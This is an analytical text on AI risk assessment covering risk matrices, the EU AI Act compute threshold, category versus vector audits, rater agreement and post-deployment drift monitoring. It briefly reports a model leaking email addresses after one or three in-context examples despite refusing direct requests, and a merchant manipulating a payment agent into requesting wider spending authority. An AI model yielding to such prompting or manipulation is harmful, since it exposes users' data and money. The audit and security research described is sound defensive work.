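A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one side, severity on the other, and a label such as "low" or "high" in each cell. Organisations use these tables for many purposes, from oil wells to hospital safety, and ARC's impact and likelihood ratings follow the same idea. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same label to risks of very different sizes, and sometimes it gives the smaller risk the higher label.

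Krisper retells an example from Cox in which a risk matrix from a US military standard gives the lower rating to the larger total loss. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent", the highest frequency category. The matrix rates the one-ounce spill "medium" because its severity is negligible, and it rates the ten-pound spill "high". But the one-ounce spills add up to 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the other machine spills.

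The errors are worst when frequent harms tend to be mild and severe ones rare. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's argument with a two-by-two matrix. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, that the matrix divides each at 0.5, and that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 is rated "medium" because one value is above 0.5, while a hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated "low" because both are below it. If risk is frequency times severity, the "medium" hazard has a risk of 0.035 and the "low" one 0.14, four times as much. Under these assumptions, every "low" hazard is at least as risky as every "medium" one, so an organisation that followed the labels would do worse than one that chose at random.

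Real hazards may not fit this pattern so neatly. Vatanpour and colleagues tested it on twelve infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions, where frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix put the infections in the right order, although the risks it labelled "low" differed by a factor of 1,000. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added invented hazards that followed the same trend. They concluded that the problem is real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions without determining them. The test shows that the mathematical possibility of reversals is little guide to their frequency, but twelve infections are too few to show how common they are elsewhere.

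Even the choice of whether high or low numbers mean worse risks can change a ranking. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), which summarises research by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, reports on 30 papers from the oil and gas industry. In 25 of them a higher number meant a worse risk, and in the other five a lower number did. On scales from 1 to 5 where 5 is worst, a risk with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 1 has a product of 5, while a risk with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3 has a product of 6, so the second ranks as worse. If the scales are reversed so that 1 is worst, the products become 1 × 5 = 5 and 4 × 3 = 12, and the first risk ranks as worse because its product is lower.

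Thomas and colleagues also found that rankings could change when they moved the boundaries between categories. The highest category in their example starts at $20 million, so a $20 million loss gets the same severity score as a $50 billion loss. An AI risk scale whose top impact rating is "catastrophic" could easily have the same problem, since a company may use that word both for its own bankruptcy and for a pandemic.

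Krisper proposes replacing matrices with estimated ranges and probabilities. This would avoid arithmetic on labels, and an estimate such as "between 2 and 40 wrong payments a month" is easier to test than "likelihood 3". For new kinds of AI risk, though, there may be so little data that the range is also a guess. A guessed range would still be an improvement if the assessor made it wide enough to show the uncertainty.

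Others want to repair the matrix. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes deriving public warning levels from probabilistic forecasts, using a method that can be checked against what happened afterwards. Weather services can make that check every day, while an AI company may wait years for the event it fears. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 people and found that a matrix was not always better than plain text, so visual appeal isn't a strong reason to keep matrices. People understood a matrix better when its labels reflected how quickly the underlying values grew.

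### A threshold on one vector

The EU AI Act's rule for the most capable general-purpose models avoids aggregation by using one vector. Under *Article 51*, a model is classed as "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

This threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and no one has to agree on how persuasive the model is or imagine how criminals might use it. A common approximation is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then multiply by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens would need about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while 17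 trillion tokens would bring it to 1.02 × 10^25, just above.

A model's risk changes little between 16 and 17 trillion training tokens. Training compute is a loose proxy for capability. Better methods or data can make a small model more capable than an older, larger one, and a model can also perform better if it uses more computing power to answer each question. Training compute also doesn't account for the model's tools, users or safeguards.

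The law partly makes up for this by allowing exceptions in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using a longer list of criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Compute therefore determines whether the Commission or the provider has to make the case, which is a reasonable use of a simple measurement as long as the exceptions work quickly.

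The Code of Practice uses more vectors once a provider is covered. It calls for providers to run brief tests of a model at set trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power during use, or affordances such as tools. A provider could therefore retest a model when the model first gets internet access, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

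A fixed threshold also fits badly with the condition, repeated in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, that systemic risks are specific to the most advanced models. The set of most advanced models changes every year, but the threshold stays at 10^25. The European Commission's safety chapter, written with 5 to 15 providers in mind, cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years.

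These two figures aren't directly comparable, because one provider can have many models. Fifteen companies with ten large models each would account for 150 models. So the estimate doesn't show how many more companies the rules will reach. The drafters clearly expected, however, that the threshold would stop singling out the most advanced models. They suggested that the Commission raise it, give providers a fast way to contest the presumption, consider thresholds based on capabilities, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks at the frontier.

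The AI Act, as adopted by the European Parliament, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, four months before enforcement was due to begin, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had called for one. Tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months.

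### Categories cut from dimensions

Engin and Hand argue that regulators can use both categories and dimensions. Regulators need categories to make decisions, but they can build them by measuring systems on stable dimensions and setting thresholds that can change as evidence accumulates.

Body mass index, one of their models, is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Doctors use 25 as the threshold for "overweight" and 30 for "obese", which someone 1.75 metres tall crosses at about 77 and 92 kilograms. If doctors moved a threshold, some people's category would change, but everyone's measurements would remain valid. The index also loses information, as every score does. A muscular athlete and a sedentary office worker can have the same index, so a careful doctor considers more than the index.

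Moving a threshold can change the apparent number of cases. Engin and Hand note that changes to the diagnostic thresholds for autism in 1987 and 1994 directly influenced how many people received the diagnosis. Similarly, a regulator that lowered a threshold for "high-risk" AI would count more high-risk systems even if no system had changed. To distinguish the effect of the new threshold from a real change in the systems, the regulator would need the underlying measurements as well as the labels.

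Engin and Hand's other main example is credit scoring. Lenders score borrowers continuously and move the threshold for a loan according to the economy and their own appetite for risk. Engin and Hand cite research by Kelly and colleagues showing that even the definitions of "good" and "bad" customers are adjustable. A lender might count someone as bad after one missed payment or after three, and outcomes may be easier to predict under a slightly less ideal definition.

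The comparison with banks supports adjustable thresholds, but it's less helpful for deciding who should adjust them. A bank that relaxes its lending threshold loses its own money if borrowers don't repay. If an AI company relaxes its threshold for safety tests, most of the harm may fall on other people, so the company has less reason to be careful. This is a reason to let a regulator set the important thresholds, or at least to make companies publish them and explain each change.

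Engin and Hand also warn against moving thresholds too often, because this leaves companies unsure of the rules and confuses their daily work. In their view, the aim is to find the best degree of adaptability rather than the highest. They compare this to a trade-off in statistics, where a model that is too simple misses real patterns and one that is too flexible mistakes random noise for a pattern. Similarly, rigid categories miss real changes in AI systems, while categories that shift constantly react to trivial ones.

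They don't say how often thresholds should change, and the 10^25 rule suggests that changing them too rarely is currently the more likely mistake. The drafters of the EU's safety chapter recommend reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. The same schedule would suit thresholds. A company planning a new model could then work out which rules will apply for most of the model's development, and the regulator would have a fixed date for deciding whether the threshold still covers the right models.

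## Auditing against categories and against vectors

An audit checks a claim about a system. It needs a bounded scope, a test, a measured value, a standard for judging that value, and a result that another auditor could reproduce. "Is the refund agent safe?" is too vague to audit, but "Can the agent pay more than 200 dollars without approval?" is much better because it specifies one system, one action and one limit.

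The scope of an audit determines how much there is to test. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, borrows the term "operational design domain" from automated driving, where it means the conditions a system is designed to work in. Khlaaf argues that evaluating a general-purpose model isn't feasible without a defined domain, because the model has too many applications, each with its own risks. The refund agent's domain might be emails in English about orders from the past year. A category such as "privacy" doesn't set these limits, so the auditor has to add them. A profile sets some, such as which records the agent sees, but could easily omit the language of the emails.

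### From a named risk to a grade

Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, has published a taxonomy based on its audits of over fifty systems in twelve sectors. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes 10 categories, which divide into 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. Each subcategory is meant to suit a single test procedure, so Eticas splits a risk that needs two different methods and merges risks that auditors would always test together.

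Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that almost all taxonomies of AI risk only list risks. A typical entry doesn't specify what test to run, what to measure or which result would be bad. Many lists also mix harms with their mechanisms and causes, but an auditor has to measure a harm such as "discriminatory outcomes", look for a mechanism such as "dataset bias" and recommend changes to a possible root cause such as "lack of team diversity". Management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 cover whether a company has a procedure for assessing impacts, not how its model behaves in a test.

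Their worked example is the leakage of personal data by GPT-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. The model is long out of date, so the example demonstrates the method and is no guide to current models. The audit has five steps:

1. **Risk and mechanism.** A model can leak personal data in several ways. In *disclosure*, someone enters the data during use and the model later reveals it to someone else. In *memorization*, the model repeats data from its training. The example tests the disclosure of email addresses.
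2. **Test.** One prompt asks for the address directly. Another first shows the model an example of itself disclosing personal data, and a third shows it three examples.
3. **Measurement.** The disclosure rate is the share of trials in which the address appears in the output. It was 0% without an example, 51% with one and 84% with three.
4. **Severity.** Fixed bands convert each rate to a severity from 0 to 5. The three rates became 1, 4 and 5.
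5. **Grade.** The highest severity determines the grade, which was E, the worst on a scale from A to E. The result was also marked "systemic" because two of the three tests had a severity of 3 or more.

The most useful finding is that the model refused direct requests but complied after a single example, which the average disclosure rate of 45% would hide. The severity bands also differ by mechanism. The highest band starts at 60% for disclosure but at 30% for memorization, because people who type in their own data have some idea that they are exposing it. A rate of 51% would therefore be a 4 for disclosure and a 5 for memorization.

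Another auditor who used the same prompts, model version and bands should reach the same grade. But the grade depends heavily on which tests the auditor includes, since the direct request alone would have produced a severity of 1. It also depends on the bands, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues call a first calibration and expect to refine. If the top band for disclosure had started at 85%, the highest severity would have been 4.

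There is still little evidence for the method. The leakage rates are published results from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, and don't come from an audit of a live system. Eticas has run the whole procedure on parts of only two categories, privacy and bias. It keeps the thresholds for most other risks private, so outside auditors can use its names for the risks but not most of its standards. Eticas has a commercial interest in the method, which the paper discloses. The paper also shows where tests are missing, such as for data that crosses from one customer to another, so readers are less likely to think the taxonomy is complete.

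The example also blurs the contrast between categories and vectors. The auditors could test the "privacy" category only after they had specified a mechanism, a type of data and the amount of pressure on the model. These can vary separately, much like the vectors in a profile.

### Inspecting a profile

An auditor who starts from the refund agent's profile would inspect the agent's connected tools, approval settings, logs and payment account permissions, and read the developers' declaration of what it can do. The auditor could then check these records against each other. For example, if the log contains payments but the developers didn't declare a payment tool, the declaration is wrong. In a large organisation, a central team could do this for every agent and catch the undeclared capabilities that ARC's risk register misses.

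*Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for scoring the risks of agents, has the head of the business line rate how much harm an agent could do and requires the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign. Its score for tools, however, counts those in the agent's declared toolset, so failing to declare a tool would lower the score.

The leakage audit and a test of the refund limit show how the two approaches meet the same requirements:

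| | Category: leakage of personal data | Vector: payment without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One model, email addresses, three kinds of prompt | One agent and its payment account |
| Test | Ask for an address that someone entered earlier | Request refunds of 199, 200 and 201 dollars |
| Measured value | Share of trials that reveal the address | Largest refund paid without approval |
| Standard | Eticas's severity bands | The shop's limit of 200 dollars |
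| Reproducible if the second auditor has | The same prompts, model version and bands | The same settings and access to the payment log |

The payment test is easier to reproduce because the shop has already set the limit in dollars. It is also narrower, because it can show that the limit works but not that 200 dollars is a sensible limit. An auditor has to run the model to find the 51% disclosure rate, because it can't be worked out from a list of permissions.

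Inspecting settings can also miss security problems. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) examines AP2, a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments with signed authorisations. The researchers built a test system and a scanner, then tried the scanner on 18 planted weaknesses across four set-ups. Checks of code and configuration alone found 10. The scanner found 14 when it also compared the rules that different parts of the system followed and ran simulated attacks. The test was small and used the researchers' own system, but it supports using more than one kind of evidence.

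Valid records can also mislead. In one of the paper's attack scenarios, a customer asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than 50 dollars. A dishonest merchant persuades the agent to request authority to spend up to 80 dollars, supposedly as headroom, and the customer approves it. The signatures are all genuine, so an auditor who checked only them would find nothing wrong. In another scenario, a merchant on a shared platform obtains a payment token belonging to a rival's customer, but the log records only that the platform issued the token. To be useful as evidence, a log has to show who requested an action as well as which system carried it out.

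### Why grades need a scoring guide

An auditor can check a limit in dollars directly, but can't check a grade, such as 3 for autonomy, until someone has written down what the grade means. *Recursive Governance* ties its autonomy scale to observable practices. An agent gets 1 if a person approves every action, 3 if someone reviews its combined logs daily, and 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. An auditor can then test a grade of 3 by finding out, for example, whether anyone opened the logs yesterday.

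Auditors can still disagree about how to apply some written levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), which is separate from the Singaporean ARC, defines three levels for each of twelve dimensions. On autonomy, an agent gets 2 if it acts but a person can intervene, and 3 if it operates with no real-time oversight. If the shop's manager could freeze the refund agent's payments at any time but never watches them, one auditor might reasonably choose 2 and another 3. The choice matters because a single 3 on any dimension puts the whole system in the highest risk tier.

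*SkillVetBench* (2026), a tool that scores the security of add-ons for AI agents, shows the written levels next to each score. A reader can then see which description the rater applied and dispute it, although two raters may still choose different levels.

Small disagreements also add up when a profile has many dimensions. If two auditors agree on each of twelve dimensions 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent across dimensions, they will produce identical profiles only about 54% of the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54).

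### How often raters agree

Raw agreement can make a classification look more reliable than it is. If two auditors each label 90% of systems "low-risk" at random, they will agree on 82% of systems by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If the two auditors agreed on 90% of systems, their kappa would be only 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly and can handle more than two raters.

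Much of the evidence on rating by vectors comes from CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 users of version 3.1 to rate four flaws each. On the "scope" metric, which records whether a flaw affects components beyond the vulnerable one, people split about 60 to 40 and agreement was close to zero. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of those 59 gave different severity ratings. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference, but people who used the official documentation did better. About 30% had never read it. Version 4.0 later dropped the scope metric.

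Organisations also score the same flaw differently. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the scores that the US National Vulnerability Database and the organisation that published the flaw each gave to 44,180 flaws. Of 266 such organisations, 194 (73%) typically differed from the database on at least one of the eight metrics. Some of these differences are legitimate, so the 73% is not an error rate. For example, a company that ships a program with an extra protection switched on can rightly rate a flaw as less severe.

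With CVSS vectors, an auditor can at least find where two raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues traced many disputes to particular metrics, such as a flaw's impact or the privileges an attacker needs. In one case from *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how language models score reports of software flaws, the report didn't specify who calls the vulnerable function. This left the attack route ambiguous, and the human reviewers and some of the models interpreted it in opposite ways. An auditor who knows which metric is in dispute can ask for the missing fact.

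Agreement on a final label can be high even with many inputs. In *Beyond the Mandate*, eight people from universities and industry used AIVSS, the scoring system for flaws in AI agents, to rate 25 threats to AP2. Each person rated 15 of the threats on 11 CVSS metrics and 10 factors specific to agents, and the researchers then calculated the severity bands. Pairs of raters agreed on the band 92% of the time, and alpha was 0.80, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.98. The raters had practised on two examples first, and the questionnaire fixed the set-up for each threat, which probably helped. But the paper reports agreement only on the bands, and raters can reach the same band from different inputs.

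Raters without a detailed guide agreed much less in *Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool that helps developers anticipate harms from AI. Seven people rated 895 possible harms, with three raters for each, by how far they agreed with the statements "this harm is likely to happen" and "this harm is severe". The average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, which means the raters agreed with each other barely more than they would by chance. This is a reason for users of risk registers such as the Singaporean ARC to be wary of likelihood and impact ratings whose levels are not defined in writing.

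Categories can work well when there are few of them and the rules are clear. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers used a written rulebook to sort failures into four root causes. When the researchers had 31 incidents labelled again, kappa was 0.89. Results are more mixed for broader taxonomies:

- **Incidents involving children.** For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two people independently coded 150 of 1,331 incidents. Agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the AI had failed.
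- **Security incidents.** For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people coded five incidents. Their agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and was lowest on harm, although five incidents are too few to show that harm is generally harder to classify.
- **Responses to incidents.** Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, had two people and a language model label 300 records. Kappa was 0.17 for one subcategory and 0.91 for another, so an average for a whole taxonomy can hide categories that raters apply very inconsistently.

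Language models now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other on some of these tasks. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tested how consistently raters matched incidents to a precisely worded question. They report kappas of 0.69 and 0.81 between a model and people, and 0.56 and 0.68 between people, though from very few pairs of raters. But in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, agreement between a model and the human coders was only about 0.55.

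*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to sort risks described by developers into the domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The model matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 50 risks, and it matched 83% of the repository's own human labels. Many mismatches occurred where domains overlap. For example, the repository files the risk of a system that works perfectly but is used for a purpose its creators didn't intend under AI system safety, while the model chose malicious use, and either is defensible.

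Rao and colleagues reviewed the labels in their own catalogue and judged fewer than 1% to be wrong. But people who check a plausible label may well accept it even if they would have chosen a different one. To test whether a classification is reproducible, the second auditor should therefore work without seeing the first auditor's answer.

### Coverage without agreement

Huwyler reports that his taxonomy of nine domains and 53 "sub-threats" covered all 133 incidents he reviewed from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Misuse accounted for 81 incidents, unreliable outputs for 36, supply-chain problems for 7, and the other six domains for the remaining 9. He recommends the taxonomy to auditors as a "definitive" checklist for completeness.

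Full coverage means only that every incident fit into some category. A taxonomy with the single category "AI problem" would also cover all 133 incidents. Two auditors could each place every incident in Huwyler's taxonomy and still choose different categories for all of them.

Two people classifying the same incident are likely to disagree because some of the sub-threats overlap. If someone copies a model by sending it thousands of questions, the incident could be an "extraction attack" in the adversarial domain or "model theft" in the intellectual property domain. A contaminated open-source model could belong under poisoning or supply chain. Huwyler doesn't report a second coder or any measure of agreement. Because misuse is so common, two people who assigned domains at random in the proportions he found would agree on about 45% of incidents, so an actual agreement rate of 60% would be only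 about 15 percentage points better than chance.

The paper is also inconsistent. The methods section gives 52 sub-threats, but the published lists add up to 53. It also names unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures, but misuse is the most common in the results. The sample is another reason to doubt that the list of threats is complete. Huwyler suggests that biases and drift are rare in the sample because companies seldom disclose internal failures, so a checklist tested only on public incidents could miss these problems.

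### The missing comparison

There seems to be no published study in which auditors assessed the same AI systems once by category and once by vector. The studies of classification under the EU AI Act didn't include a vector method, and the small trial of software for the Singaporean ARC collected users' opinions but didn't compare the software with a category system.

The nearest equivalent, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), compares how several scoring systems rate the same flaws in ordinary software. The systems include CVSS, which is built from graded attributes, and SSVC, which sorts flaws into four categories. CVSS agreed with each of the other systems about as often as chance would predict (kappa between −0.01 and 0.01). But CVSS measures only severity, while SSVC indicates how urgently an organisation should act, so the two can disagree without either being wrong.

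A fair comparison of the two methods for AI would have to test both on the same question. Researchers could ask two groups of auditors which of 30 AI agents need another control before launch, with one group using categories and the other using vectors. They could then measure how often auditors within each group agreed, how long the audits took and which later failures each group missed.

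## Monitoring systems that change after deployment

An audit describes a system as it was on the day of the audit. Afterwards its developer may update the model, its owner may connect another tool, and the people who supervise it may pay less attention. *Drift* is a change in a system's profile after someone has assessed it, whether or not anyone intended the change. The refund agent could drift in at least four ways and still be a customer-service tool in the same tier of the AI Act:

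- **A new tool.** The shop connects the agent to its courier's booking system, so a mistaken refund can now also send out a replacement.
- **A wider permission.** The limit for refunds without approval rises from 200 to 500 dollars.
- **A model update.** The company that supplies the model replaces it, and the new version is readier to believe customers who send no photo of the damage.
- **Less checking.** Staff still approve the large refunds, but they stop reading the emails first.

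The shop can find the first two changes in its own settings. The supplier may make the third without telling anyone, and the fourth happens outside the software. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, point out that an agent can stay fully authorised and still become unsafe without any change to its code. They cite Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, in which task success fell by 42%, with the decline typically starting after 73 interactions. The shop's agent handles that many refunds in a week. But Rath simulated groups of agents working together, so the figure may not apply to an agent that works alone.

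### Post-market monitoring and incident reports

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, to check that it still meets the requirements. *Article 72* (AI Act Service Desk), which sets out this duty, makes a monitoring plan part of the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan, three months before the high-risk duties begin for Annex III systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions that a plan should answer, such as how the provider detects changes in the data and what triggers corrective action.

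Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities, and the deadline depends on the type of harm. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights. An authority that receives reports of the same kind of failure from three hospitals can see a pattern that no single hospital could.

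The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection as one aim of serious incident reports. An incident has usually harmed someone before anyone reports it, but the report can still help prevent harm to others. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU AI Act relies largely on information that providers submit before a system goes on sale and then update periodically. A regulator may therefore have a description that was accurate when the provider wrote it but doesn't show how the agent behaves now.

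Public incident databases also tend to record harm late. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for an earlier signal in 5.7 million Reddit posts. A language model flagged 575,000 of them as describing harm from AI and sorted these into 12 categories. Complaints about privacy and security breaches by agents, for example, grew steadily. When the researchers checked 50 of the flagged posts, only 35 were about harm from AI. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 would be false alarms, although the later sorting was meant to remove some of them.

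The refund agent isn't high-risk, so the Act's monitoring and incident duties don't apply to it. Even if they did, a run of misdirected 180-dollar refunds would hardly count as serious harm to property.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The changed system legally counts as new, but EU guidance on product rules lets the provider skip tests of anything the change did not affect.

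Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies the definition of substantial modification to a retailer's tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. It is less clear whether a modification is substantial if the retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's own settings page, or if the vendor swaps the underlying model for a newer one. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on such cases, and the Commission was still preparing them when Schnurr wrote in June.

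For systems already in the high-risk tier, the rule can therefore cover changes in tools, autonomy or human oversight if they affect compliance. Outside the tier, a change still counts only if it gives the system a new, high-risk purpose, which a higher refund limit does not.

The Act lets systems that keep learning after sale change in ways the provider determined and documented in advance. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) applies this to a credit agent that modifies the software around its model. An automatic gate accepts or rejects each proposed change and logs its decision before any change takes effect, so an examiner can see both accepted and rejected changes. However, the design does not monitor bias, and the test data recorded no protected attributes such as ethnicity, so the experiments couldn't show whether the accepted changes were fair.

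Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment, because a broader one covers more later changes. This is useful if the provider tests the whole range of changes, but if it only describes that range, the system can drift a long way without a new assessment.

An update that improves one system can cause trouble in another. For example, a hospital might use one system to estimate how risky an operation will be, and a ward alarm from another company that uses the estimate to set its sensitivity. The first company recalibrates its system, as its plan allows, and the estimates for elderly patients improve. But the alarm's maker tested the alarm on the old estimates, so it may now give worse warnings even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. Article 72 does require providers to analyse interactions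 with other AI systems "where relevant", which could reveal the problem if the two companies share enough data.

Gradual drift is harder still. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that EU product law developed its test for software updates, which happen on a particular day, whereas an agent may build up memory over months or find new ways to combine its tools. They recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing it when the difference passes a set threshold. These snapshots are effectively profiles, so a provider would need something like vectors to tell when the category rule applies.

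Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't lawfully go on the EU market if nobody can trace its drift, although this will matter in practice only once the postponed duties apply.

### Changes within a level

An update can matter to a system's users even if it doesn't require a new assessment. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that advises emergency doctors whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After the hospitals' scanners get new software, the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some patients over 75. Doctors who had learned when to trust the system are still relying on their experience with the previous version.

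Ferrario and Hatherley propose recording a system's measurements as a list and assigning the list to one of a few levels. In their simplest example, any accuracy above 0.9 is in the top level, so a fall from 0.97 to 0.91 leaves the level unchanged. They therefore also propose telling users about an update if the measurements have moved more than a set distance from their launch values.

The result of this comparison depends on its starting point. Suppose the system first recommends transfer for 20% of patients over 75, each update adds two percentage points, and the threshold is a change of five points. If the provider compares each version with the previous one, it will never see a change of more than two points. If it compares each version with the original, the third update will cross the threshold, at 26%. Every later version will also be over the threshold, even if the update changes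 nothing, unless the provider resets the starting point after telling the doctors.

The rule also depends on what the provider measures. If the list contained only overall accuracy, the distance would stay small and the doctors would hear nothing about older patients. Telling them about every update would not work, because they would soon stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a one-line banner for doctors and a full record for auditors. They haven't tested the method on a real system.

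### Four trust thresholds

Monitoring by vectors means measuring a system's profile repeatedly and changing the oversight when a value crosses a threshold. Engin and Hand use three dimensions (authority, autonomy and accountability) and name four thresholds at which they expect the relationship between people and an AI system to change.

| Threshold | What changes | Example in the shop | Change in oversight |
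|---|---|---|---|
| Verification to delegation | People can no longer check every output | Refunds rise from 100 to 2,000 a week | Audit samples statistically and handle exceptions better |
| Process to outcome | Seeing how the system works no longer gives enough assurance | The log of the agent's steps is too long to follow | Check whether the results are right |
| Information to authority | The system moves from recommending to deciding | The agent pays small refunds alone | Strengthen the power to override and formalise accountability |
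| Individual to collective | Behaviour emerges from several systems together | The agent settles damage claims with the courier's agent | Monitor the whole network |

Crossing a threshold is dangerous when the old oversight stays in place, but it isn't a failure in itself. A shop with 2,000 refunds a week, for example, may do better with good sampling than with tired staff who approve every one.

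Engin and Hand suggest that, to notice a crossing, a hospital track the override rate, how quickly the system responds to unexpected inputs, and how responsibility passes between technical and medical teams. Banks could use dashboards that show how a trading algorithm's decision boundaries move.

The override rate is the most useful of the three hospital indicators because it reflects authority in practice. Response time is a weak measure of autonomy, since a closely supervised system can also be fast. None of the three would show that several systems had begun to behave as a group. Engin and Hand don't specify what values would count as crossing a threshold, and they give no data on whether the indicators provide useful warning.

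### When staff stop overriding the agent

Suppose the shop's staff still have to approve every refund. In the first ten weeks they correct or reject 80 of the agent's 1,000 drafts, an override rate of 8%. A year later they override 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. The rate may have fallen because the agent improved or because the staff stopped reading the drafts.

Asking staff how much they trust an agent isn't enough to establish whether they check its work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people rated an AI system and chose whether to hand it a task. In 79% of the trials with a high trust rating, they still chose to verify its work or not use it. These were stated choices in an experiment, so they don't show what people do after a year of routine approvals, but they are a good reason to measure checking directly.

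The shop can do this by blind re-review. It draws 200 approved refunds at random and, for each one, gives an experienced employee the customer's email and the order records, but not the agent's draft or the colleague's decision. The employee works out the refund independently, and the shop compares that answer with the approved one.

If the agent still gets 80 drafts in 1,000 wrong and staff catch only 5, then 75 of the 995 approved refunds are wrong, which is about 7.5%, or 15 in a sample of 200. If the agent has improved and staff catch the few errors that remain, the sample should contain almost none. The difference between 15 errors and almost none is easy to see, but the shop should still look into each disagreement because the re-reviewer will sometimes be wrong.

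Both explanations may also be partly true. If the sample contains 6 real mistakes, or 3%, there are about 30 wrong refunds among the 995, plus the 5 that staff caught. The agent's error rate would then have fallen from at least 8% to about 3.5%, but staff would now be catching only one error in seven, and neither fact could be learned from the override rate alone.

Reviewing the sample takes about 17 hours at five minutes per refund. A sample of 20 would take less than two hours, but even if 7.5% of approved refunds were wrong, there would be a 21% chance of finding no mistakes (0.925²⁰ ≈ 0.21).

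Either result is a reason to change the process. If the agent has improved, staff can check a regular sample of its drafts instead of approving every one, and spend the time saved on other work. If staff have stopped reading the drafts, the agent is in effect making decisions it was only meant to inform, though nobody decided that it should. The shop could have staff work out some refunds themselves before they see the agent's draft.

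### Risk in a sequence of actions

Override rates and samples are based on individual refunds, but some harms are visible only across several transactions. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of a 4,800-dollar transfer. One is normal, but five in a row to the same destination suggest that someone is splitting a large payment to stay below a reporting limit. A check that only compares each transfer with the limit will pass all five.

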